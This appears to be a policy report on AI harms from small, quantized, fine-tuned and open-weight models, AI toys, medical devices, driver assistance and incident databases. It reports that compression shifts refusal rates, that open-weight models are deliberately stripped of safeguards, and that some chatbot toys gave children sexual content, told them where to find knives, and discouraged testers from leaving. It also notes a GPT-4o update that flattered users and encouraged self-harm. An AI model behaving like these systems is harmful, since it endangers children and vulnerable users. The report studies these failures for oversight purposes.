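Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose quality score rose by 8 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. With Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit format, refusals changed by less than 3 points in every model, though Kadadekar's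 other safety checks still rejected one of the six copies.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their compressed 4-bit copies. One copy was more likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun, by 6 points according to an AI judge and by about 19 according to human labels, with a wide margin of error. A second, made from Llama 3.2 3B, complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it refused more harmless requests worded like attacks. The third showed no significant change.

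Kadadekar also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and found that its AWQ and GPTQ copies refused over 20 points less often. The two results differ in direction for 4-bit copies of the same model, though they aren't strictly comparable because the prompts were different. Kaya's experiments help explain how this can happen. When Kaya scrambled the rounding errors but kept their size the same, the effects on refusals averaged out to almost nothing. When Kaya reversed the errors, the effect reversed too. The effect depends on exactly how rounding changes each parameter, which can't be determined from the number of bits or the loss of quality.

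The choice of model can affect refusals more than compression does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five uncompressed models refused from 10.2% to 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a wider gap than the change compression caused in any single model. Two of the five still lost a substantial share of their refusals when compressed to 4 bits.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

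Deliberately removing a model's safeguards takes little effort. In May 2026 The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) described how quickly it can happen, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that removal, which once took time and deep expertise, had recently become much easier and more popular. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the safeguards of every one.

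10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens next. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 known producers of such models. It found 17,727 repositories, the pages from which people download a model or data set, and used GPT-5 to sort them and exclude 30% as false matches. Of the 12,360 that remained, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, 3,471 were original models whose safeguards somebody had intentionally removed. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, ready to run on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 data sets.

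Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are the most common, making up 41% of the entries. They run easily on gaming graphics cards and laptops, and all of them are far below any frontier threshold. As removing safeguards became easier, production rose from about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

Many people make these models, but a few accounts do much of the distribution. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those published only one, while three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Each original led to 2.4 copies on average, but 192 originals from one popular producer led to about 1,800, or about nine each.

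10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37% of the total, and tools for processing documents make up 16%. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025. The rise began months before the surge in new models, when existing ones became easier to install, so convenience may matter more to application builders than the number of models available.

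These figures count repositories, so they measure supply rather than use. Several repositories may hold the same model, and one with no users counts as much as one with a million. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) between them, an average of seven each, which suggests that most have a small audience. The keyword search finds models that advertise their lack of safeguards but misses those that lost them by accident, along with anything on private servers or other model-sharing sites. No human checked the AI model's sorting, and 10a Labs didn't measure its error rate.

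A label saying that a model's safeguards have been removed doesn't prove that they are gone. 10a Labs cites an earlier study of 8,608 models with such labels, which found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests and so still refused about a quarter.

However, some of the harm is already well established. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models, related to the one in the phone app, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

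### Why nobody can take a release back

Deleting a repository removes one place to download a model. Copies remain in other accounts, in other formats and on other websites, and everyone who has already downloaded the model still has it and can upload it again. Even if every copy without safeguards were deleted, somebody could download the original and remove its safeguards again in minutes.

10a Labs saw a partial test of this when one of the three biggest distributors disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection, along with its 936 compressed copies. The company says these models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't report how many of them people could still find.

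Three accounts do most of the copying, so action against them would affect more of the supply than action against individual producers. It would also remove many other models. One of the three accounts has published more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of them as stripped of their safeguards. The producers of the original models would remain, and other accounts could take over the copying.

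A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but every user would have to choose to install it.

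A company such as the insurer is likely to keep using an outdated model for practical reasons. If the original developer discovers a serious fault and releases a corrected model, the insurer has to hear about it, fine-tune the new model on its letters, compress it again and replace a system that seems to work. If the insurer rented a closed model instead, the developer could make the correction itself.

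### Testing the copy that people use

An evaluation applies to the version of the model that the evaluators ran. The insurer's customers receive letters written by a different version, which the insurer has fine-tuned and may also have quantized. Each step can change how often the model refuses, and the changes may add up or partly cancel out. Good results for the original are still useful, but they can't replace a test of the version in use.

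Kaya found that even an 8-bit copy, which predicted text almost identically to the original, received a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts. The changes went in both directions, so the overall rate stayed about the same. An engineer who tried only ten dangerous questions before and after compression could easily see a change in that rate where there was none, or miss a real one. Kaya recommends giving both versions the same hundreds of prompts and comparing the totals. Fraser and colleagues report that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up can also noticeably shift a model's safety results, so one good result may not hold for the next version.

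Kadadekar offers a less resource-intensive first check, which tests whether the wording of a copy's refusals has changed. It flagged all ten copies that met, or nearly met, the definition of losing their refusals without a drop in quality, and put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. Kadadekar tuned the check on those same copies, so it may do worse on others.

For small models, computing power isn't the main obstacle. Putting all 12,538 of Han and Takahashi's prompts to all 2,700 derivatives would produce about 34 million answers. At 200 tokens each, from models with around 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to

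2 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (6.8 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about four times what the insurer spent on fine-tuning. Having AI judges grade the answers would cost more, but probably still less than 1% of the computing that went into training the insurer's original model. What is missing is somebody with the job of doing it. Seth and colleagues think the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to find and repair the damage, and whether the law should require that is a separate matter. A user who downloads a compressed copy from a stranger may not even be able to tell which original to compare it with.

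Safeguards lost by accident can be repaired. Han and Takahashi built a small patch from the original Llama model and applied it to all the model's derivatives without further training. The patch raised their average safety score by 8.5 points, to slightly above the original's, but also raised their refusal rate on harmless requests by about 2 points. It does not prevent deliberate removal, since anyone who wants a model without safeguards can leave the patch off.

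### What openness offers in return

Much of this evidence exists because the models are open. Kaya and Kadadekar could download the original models and compare them with compressed copies. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model, so they have to rely on the company's assurance that a cheaper version behaves like the one it tested. Casper and colleagues, who include prominent AI risk researchers, also credit open weights with spreading research and power more widely. They cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

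Most people who modify models seem to have ordinary purposes. Han and Takahashi's shortlist includes models for writing code, operating other software and screening out unsafe content. The insurer also has a good reason to run its own model, because its customers' letters never have to leave the building. Even a model without refusals can have legitimate uses, such as helping a security company test a client's network with permission.

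Outside researchers can test only published models, though. Any researcher can download and test the original model that the insurer fine-tuned, but the fine-tuned version exists only on the insurer's server. Unless the insurer tests that version, its customers will probably be the first to notice a problem.

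## What goes wrong when AI is built into everyday products?

A three-year-old with an AI teddy bear is in a worse position than the insurer's customers, because the child doesn't know what the toy shouldn't say. Adults found most of the known failures of AI toys by looking for them. By contrast, companies that make medical devices or cars with driver assistance have to report certain failures to a US regulator.

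### Toys and companion apps

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. The November 2025 report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), was the first to include toys with AI chatbots. It covers four, which the group bought for between $97 and $199 each. One could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The other three used commercially available language models.

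The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. The bear told researchers where to find knives and matches. Combs (2025) reported that it also discussed sexual subjects in depth, in conversations that sometimes lasted more than ten minutes. Two of the toys at times discouraged the researchers from leaving. The toys often answered the same question differently on different tries, so the tests show that they could give these responses but not how often a child would hear them.

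OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models, but it lets other companies build children's products on them if those companies "keep minors safe". OpenAI told PIRG that it gives these companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers have to use the tools.

Within about a week of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, carried out a safety audit and changed the bear. It also moved to another model provider, as LexisNexis reported. When PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. The tests can't show whether the new model or FoloToy's own changes caused the improvement.

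Alilo, which makes a talking plastic bunny for children as young as three, responded less effectively. After PIRG found problems with the bunny in 2025, the company said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review. A year later the bunny failed again, giving sexually explicit answers and suggesting where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). OpenAI had cut off FoloToy but had little opportunity to do the same to Alilo, because it had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

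PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs gave researchers a list of ten places to find knives. The safety filters in the panda and a toy bunny became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asked only a few questions could have judged the toys safe. A robotic pet from Ropet took photographs unexpectedly, even in a mode meant to prevent it.

Different testers can also reach very different verdicts on the same toy. In January 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media tested three toys, including Miko 3, a small robot for children aged 5 to 10. It judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". The robot's maker, Miko, says that in November PIRG named Miko's platform as having the most consistent safeguards. The company may have improved the robot in between,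 but the two groups also looked for different things. Common Sense Media objected to any toy that encourages emotional attachment, and better filters would not resolve that objection.

In November 2026 NBC News found another failure when it tested a plush cat that its maker, Contixo, advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. The cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw it from their online shops after reporters contacted them, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026). Amazon did not reply and was still selling the cat when the story appeared.

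On 23 November more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. By early December Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Contixo and Miko, and said that sellers of AI toys now needed its approval in advance. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists the brands. eBay had not followed. Amazon's removal came almost a year after the bunny's first failure became public, and it was indiscriminate, since it included both the toy that had failed twice and one of the better performers.

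California has imposed a moratorium on the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, which lasts four years from 1 January 2027. New York's covers such toys for children aged 12 and younger and lasts five years from 22 February 2027.

These efforts don't cover the whole market. The coalition that wrote to Amazon found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone, about seven times as many as PIRG tested. New ones are also easy to make. PIRG signed up as a developer with five AI companies, and only Anthropic asked how it would use the models or whether its product was for minors, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes.

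Toymakers may hold much better evidence than the testers. Curio, whose stuffed rocket was among the toys in PIRG's 2025 tests, told a local television station that it keeps transcripts for 90 days for quality and safety checks (KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*). An auditor with access to a random sample of transcripts could estimate how often children hear something dangerous. Privacy is a good reason to delete the transcripts, but deletion limits how far back anyone can look.

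Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial character, can do harm that tests of individual answers would miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother made the case public when she sued the company in October 2024, eight months after his death. The paper points out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule.

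### Where failures affecting children begin

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents that involved children, and assigned each one a main failure.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or a technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

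The most common type, with 398 incidents, was the use of AI in a setting where it broke expectations about safety or age. For example, Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The AI toys also fit this type, because an answer that is acceptable from a chatbot for adults can be dangerous from a child's toy.

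The coding method accounts for some of this pattern. The researchers assigned each incident only one main failure, the one closest to the harm. Snap's chatbot could just as reasonably count as a model that failed to adapt to a child's age. The researchers' agreement on failure types was only moderate, at 0.67 where 1 is perfect, and they treat these results as provisional. They disagreed most over neighbouring types, such as broken expectations and broken rules, both in the first row of the table. The totals in the table are therefore probably more reliable than the count of 398.

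The collection is also a poor guide to toys. The most common harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, many involving fake nude images. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, supplied 86% of the incidents. That monitor logged Common Sense Media's toy tests as an incident that had "led to direct harm", according to OECD's *AI Toys for Children Found to Cause Harmful and Inappropriate Interactions* (2026), although the harm it describes was found in a test. Some of the 1,331 incidents may also be test results.

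Even with these reservations, the study is further evidence against relying only on tests of the underlying model.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that flags a possible stroke on a brain scan, before they go on sale, and publishes a list of them. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. If the problem needs urgent action to protect the public, the manufacturer has five working days.

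Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA or the manufacturer within ten working days. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE, and warns that they do not prove that a device caused the harm and cannot be used to calculate how often such harm occurs.

A recall is a separate process. The manufacturer usually starts it, and the FDA can order one but rarely does. The FDA then classifies the recall by how dangerous the fault is. For software, a recall often means an update, so the hospital may keep using the device.

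*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, were recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Early recalls may mean that testing before sale was inadequate, or that manufacturers found faults quickly. The figure also overstates how early recalls happen, because many of the devices were new. A device that the FDA authorised in 2023, for example, had little time for a late recall before the study ended.

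The adverse event reports are much harder to interpret. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI-enabled devices. The great majority concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Most of the other devices had no reports, which may mean that they worked well or that nobody recognised their mistakes.

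A report also doesn't necessarily show whether the AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI. Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to decide.

Better-written reports would solve only part of the problem, because each one describes a single event. Suppose software for detecting strokes normally finds 90 out of 100. A hospital then buys a different scanner, and the software finds only 80. Each of the ten additional misses looks like the ones doctors already expected, and if a doctor spots the stroke anyway, there may be no injury to report. Somebody has to compare the software's answers with the final diagnoses over many patients to discover the decline. Babic and colleagues make a related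 criticism, that MAUDE was not designed to detect AI systems whose performance changes as patients or conditions change.

### Driver assistance

The driver-assistance systems that have caused the most concern can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. Ordinary crash records often don't show whether such a system was on. So in June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes above a certain severity if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers self-driving cars, and for those it requires reports of less serious crashes too. Companies originally had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it, but NHTSA extended this to five days in 2025.

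The first results, published in June 2022, showed that companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance in about ten months. Of these, 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to rank manufacturers. A company can have more reports simply because it learns of more crashes. Teslas can send crash data to the company automatically, while a manufacturer without such a connection may learn of a crash only if a customer complains.

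The counts also don't account for miles driven, which NHTSA's order does not require companies to report. Suppose one company's customers drove 3 billion miles with the system on and had 270 crashes, while another's drove 500 million miles and had 90. The first company would report three times as many crashes, but its crash rate would be half as high, at 90 per billion miles compared with 180.

Even so, investigators can find a fault without a reliable rate. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after identifying 11 crashes since January 2018 at scenes where police or other emergency services were working. It concluded that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings. That was 28 months after the investigation opened and almost six years after the first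 of the 11 crashes. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation to check whether the update had worked.

A reporting duty also depends on companies reporting honestly. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could punish the omission because the order required companies to report. No comparable AI-specific duty required anyone to report that a plush cat had described a massacre to a tester.

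### Is ordinary product regulation enough?

| | Chatbot toys | Medical devices with AI | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually reports failures | consumer groups and journalists | manufacturers and hospitals | manufacturers |
| How long action took | days for Kumma, almost a year for Alilo's bunny on Amazon | 43% of recalls within a year of authorisation | 28 months from investigation to recall for Autopilot |
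| Can a regulator list the products? | no | yes | yes |
| Main gap in the record | conversations that nobody tested | missed diagnoses and gradual decline | miles driven |

Regulated products do not get a faster response. Kumma's maker suspended sales within days, while the Autopilot recall took more than two years. A shop can remove a toy because of a few alarming conversations, but a regulator that wants a manufacturer to change 2 million cars has to establish what went wrong. Regulators are better at reaching products that get no publicity, and at finding owners once a fault is known. Amazon removed its listings, but families who had already bought the toys still had them.

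There is a good case for leaving such products to the regulators who already handle them. They know which company is responsible, and they can act without knowing how much computing went into a model. If Jiao and colleagues are right that most failures come from how people use AI in a particular setting, a car or medical regulator is better placed to find them than an agency that studies language models. A toy regulator, for example, would check whether a toy is safe for a four-year-old, whatever model it contains.

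However, regulators may still need AI-specific monitoring for products they already oversee. NHTSA's order is an example. The agency already had powers over defective cars, but it needed a new rule to find out which crashes involved automation. The FDA's general-purpose reporting system has no equivalent rule, and Handley and colleagues couldn't tell from a third of the reports they read whether AI was involved.

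Toys are an even clearer example, because they already have a US regulator. The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 498 notices of violation for toy shipments in the first half of 2025, including 65 for too much lead, according to Murray and colleagues. An inspector can measure lead against a legal limit of 100 parts per million, but there is no comparable limit on what a toy may tell a child. Companies must also tell the commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, but it is unclear whether dangerous advice counts as a defect if no child has acted on it.

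A regulator could close some of these gaps without a new agency by having existing toy inspectors carry out monitoring designed for AI. It could require toymakers to test long conversations, keep a list of AI toys and report dangerous answers as well as injuries.

Many small AI products have no existing regulator whose remit could be extended to cover them. The phone app that draws pictures is neither a toy nor a medical device, and no agency authorises it or keeps a register of its users. The insurer does have a regulator, which may hear from a customer whose claim was wrongly described in a letter. But unless the insurer mentions that an AI model drafted the letter, the regulator will record this as an ordinary insurance complaint.

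## What do public incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Public databases of AI incidents cover many industries, unlike the insurer's regulator, and their entries range from warehouse accidents to investment scams. The three main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's incident monitor, which supplied most of the cases in the study of children by Jiao and colleagues. Human editors curate the first two, while software sorts news reports for the OECD's monitor.

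### What counts as one incident

The AIID relies on people who send in cases. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to have read. The editors had compiled 1,460 incidents from these submissions.

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), an incident is an event, and the articles, court papers and other documents about it are reports. The 962 incidents that *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed had 4,743 reports, or about five each. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to add a later lawsuit to the existing incident rather than open a new one. An event counts as an incident only if it involved harm or near harm and probably would not have happened in much the same way without the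 AI system. Near harm includes a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee stops the victim from transferring money, but usually not a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down, because the safeguard worked.

Each AIID record has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, whoever was harmed, and the "implicated systems", where editors name a product or model. A record doesn't have to identify the exact model, as long as a source shows that AI was involved. Editors must not guess the developer from evidence such as market share. That rule is sensible for a public record of allegations, but it means the developer or model may go unrecorded when journalists didn't find out what was inside a product.

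AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Judging by the name, an entry can also concern a dispute over a system, or a system that contains no AI. In a 2022 comparison, *Why We Need to Know More* listed AIAAIC's basic fields as year, country, sector and "operator", while the AIID already distinguished the developer from the party responsible for the system. AIAAIC may have added fields since then, but *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that the two databases still differed so much in structure and detail that their data was complicated to combine.

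The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the roughly 1,000 clusters a day that mention AI into incidents, unrelated events and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. The methodology gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of incidents and hazards identified each day. Another model then writes a title, a summary and various labels from three of the articles.

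The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds articles to an event for only four days, so each entry covers one burst of news coverage. The OECD says that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after an accident would be another report on the same incident in the AIID, but probably a new entry in the monitor. The monitor labels entries by type of harm, industry, people affected and the system's task, but not by developer, deployer or model, so a company's name appears only if it is in the title or summary.

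These rules can greatly change a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The AIID had only 12 entries for the same year, but they described between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances, because two of them each covered large numbers of users or chatbot characters.

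### A merged count of 9,001 incidents

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three databases. They used language models to discard hazards, group records of the same event and identify who had provided and deployed each system. The main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. The combined dataset contains 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, and 6,129 of them (68%) came from the OECD's monitor alone. Some duplicates probably remain, because the researchers told the model to keep records separate when it was unsure rather than risk merging two different incidents into one.

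The study also examined regular filings by companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must tell investors about important risks. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of these incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk in either period. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of cases in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation.

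Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in securities filings. This figure doesn't count other disclosures, such as an apology in a press release or a report to a safety regulator, so the full share that companies disclosed may be higher. But the calculation covers only incidents that were already public, so it also leaves out any that only the company knows about.

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, a limitation they did not measure. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, but this is a poor measure of overrepresentation because that sample could include only companies that file with the US regulator. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that does. The monitor's coverage of countries is also fairly broad. Of the first 18 entries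 in the OECD listing in early November 2026, three concerned the United States, and the others concerned countries such as Türkiye, Brazil, Slovenia and Pakistan.

The databases are often slow as well. Among incidents with both dates on record, the date under which a database listed the incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was at least 485 days.

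### Six filters between a wrong letter and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. For example, an insurer's letter-writing tool, unknown outside the company, might produce a letter wrongly stating that a customer's policy excludes storm damage, leading her to pay for a new roof herself. That incident could fail to pass any of the six filters.

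Someone has to detect the harm first. The customer has no reason to doubt a polite, well-written letter, so she may never learn that the insurer owed her money. If she does find out, she still has to attribute the mistake to AI, and she will probably blame the employee whose name is at the bottom of the letter. The Kumma bear was obviously a chatbot, so people had no trouble attributing its behavior to AI.

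A database can record an incident only if evidence of it survives. If an insurer keeps the final letter but not the model's draft, it can't establish afterwards whether the model or an employee got the policy wrong. The insurer may also have replaced the fine-tuned model by then, and nobody else has a copy.

Next, the story has to reach someone who will report it. The insurer gains nothing from publicity and can settle the claim quietly. The price of a roof may not justify a lawsuit, and without one there are no court papers for a journalist to find. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that harms may be underrepresented if they occur inside private organisations or look like ordinary administration, and this one fits both descriptions.

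Whether a database records an incident depends on how it looks for cases. Even if a local newspaper investigates the insurer's storm claims, it might mention an automated letter only in the last paragraph. The OECD's monitor considers only clusters of news articles that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, and this story might well not be tagged. The AIID would need a reader to notice the detail and submit the article.

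Finally, the event must fall within the database's scope. The customer's loss would qualify because the AIID counts financial loss as harm, if the article establishes that the letter came from an AI system. Many warning signs would fall outside the scope. If an employee had corrected the draft before posting it, the AIID would normally exclude the mistake as an error in private drafting. A researcher's discovery that the fine-tuned model no longer refuses dangerous requests would be an "issue", the AIID's term for a harm that hasn't yet happened or been detected. Editors don't always apply such rules strictly, since three of the 12 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm were reports of safety tests.

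The losses at each filter multiply. With made-up but not unreasonable numbers, if half of all cases pass each filter, then

0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

of them reach the database. If nine in ten pass each filter, the share is

0.9^6 ≈ 53%.

A shocking answer from a popular American chatbot resembles the second situation. The user sees it immediately, knows a chatbot wrote it and posts a screenshot, and the company may issue a statement within days. The insurer's letter is probably even less likely to be recorded than the first situation.

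### Which model was it?

An incident database would have to separate incidents involving frontier models from those involving other systems to show whether oversight of frontier models misses harm from the others. There appears to be no public breakdown of incidents by model size or by whether the model was open-weight.

The existing breakdowns use other categories. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes schemes for classifying incidents by type of harm, sector, system goal and technical failure. Under one scheme, which sorts incidents by risk, the database has classified 283 incidents as malicious use and 261 as failures and limitations of the system itself. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups news coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. Atherton and McGregor's list of preferred labels distinguishes chatbots from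 coding assistants and driver assistance, but has no label for small, fine-tuned or open-weight models.

Users of the AI Incident Database (AIID) can count incidents by developer or by named product. An older classification scheme in the database listed Google as the system developer in 18 incidents and Amazon in 6, and the database now keeps a page for each company, product and model that its editors have tagged. Incidents involving ChatGPT can be counted this way, although Atherton and McGregor caution that a product from 2022 may be technically quite different from one with the same name in 2026. The insurer's model can't be tracked by name because it has no name that a journalist would know.

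The missing names also hide connections between incidents. AIID editors can link a new event to an older one as a "variant" only if both involved the same system and had similar causes and harms. If they don't know the system, they are supposed to use a looser link that implies no common cause. If ten small companies build products on the same open-weight model and a flaw in it causes similar harm in all ten, the database will contain ten loosely related events unless somebody identifies the model.

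Even entries about prominent incidents can omit which AI model was involved. The OECD listing has two entries, both dated 6 November 2026, about Artex, an open-source hacking tool. According to these entries, attackers used Artex to steal data from customers of Microsoft's cloud, sometimes within five minutes, and it was running on more than 800 servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Neither entry identifies the language model behind Artex, so a regulator can't tell from them whether the tool used frontier models, open-weight models or both.

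Missing developer names are a particular problem with deepfakes, which are faked images, recordings or videos of real people. The victim usually has only the fake and can't tell from it which program made it. Five entries in the OECD's early-November listing concerned deepfakes, including sexual images for blackmailing children in Bosnia and Herzegovina and a fraudulent investment video in Brazil. None of the five entries included the tool's name. The phone app could have produced such a picture, and neither the app nor the open-weight model inside it would appear in the record.

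It is hard to count how often the AI Incident Database lists a deepfake's developer as unknown, because its labels vary. Its *unnamed deepfake creators* page includes an incident at an Illinois high school, where the developer is listed as "Unknown deepfake technology developer", and one about a wave of deepfake pornography in South Korea, where the label is "Unnamed deepfake technology developers". A search for one label would miss the other. The *Deepfake creators* page also complicates the count, because it lists the people who imitated the late actor Robin Williams's voice as both developer and deployer, although they may have used a program that somebody else built.

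Atherton and McGregor now want editors to replace most "unknown" labels with a role that the sources support, such as "scammers", or to leave the specific name out. The change makes records more informative, but researchers can't search for "unknown" to measure how often names are missing.

The best available figure comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who classify 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents as misuse, which includes scams, cyberattacks, disinformation and deepfakes. In 1,706 of these, or 45%, the sources named neither the organisation that provided the AI system nor one that deployed it. The share without a named developer must be at least that high, because it also includes incidents where the sources named only a deployer.

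The researchers also recorded "upstream providers", meaning companies that supplied a component such as the model inside another company's product. Including these added 53 incidents to the 1,901. Alphabet supplied the component in 11 of them and Meta, which makes the open-weight Llama models, in 10. The number added may be low partly because the sample covers only companies that file with the US regulator, and many incidents involving them were already in it. But it also fits the suspicion that news reports seldom identify the suppliers behind a branded product.

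Knowing which model was used would still not explain the failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it could use. Public databases rarely contain this material because they rely on what is already public. In the insurer's case, the cause of the wrong letter could be the original model, the fine-tuning, the compression or an employee's instructions to the model. Each would need a different fix from a different party.

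The OECD is working on letting people submit incidents directly, using the format in its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). That would help with cases that never become news, but only if the person reporting knows that AI was involved.

### What a famous company's count means

Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US regulator except Alphabet. These counts don't by themselves show that the two companies have the most dangerous products, or that their products are getting worse if the counts rise.

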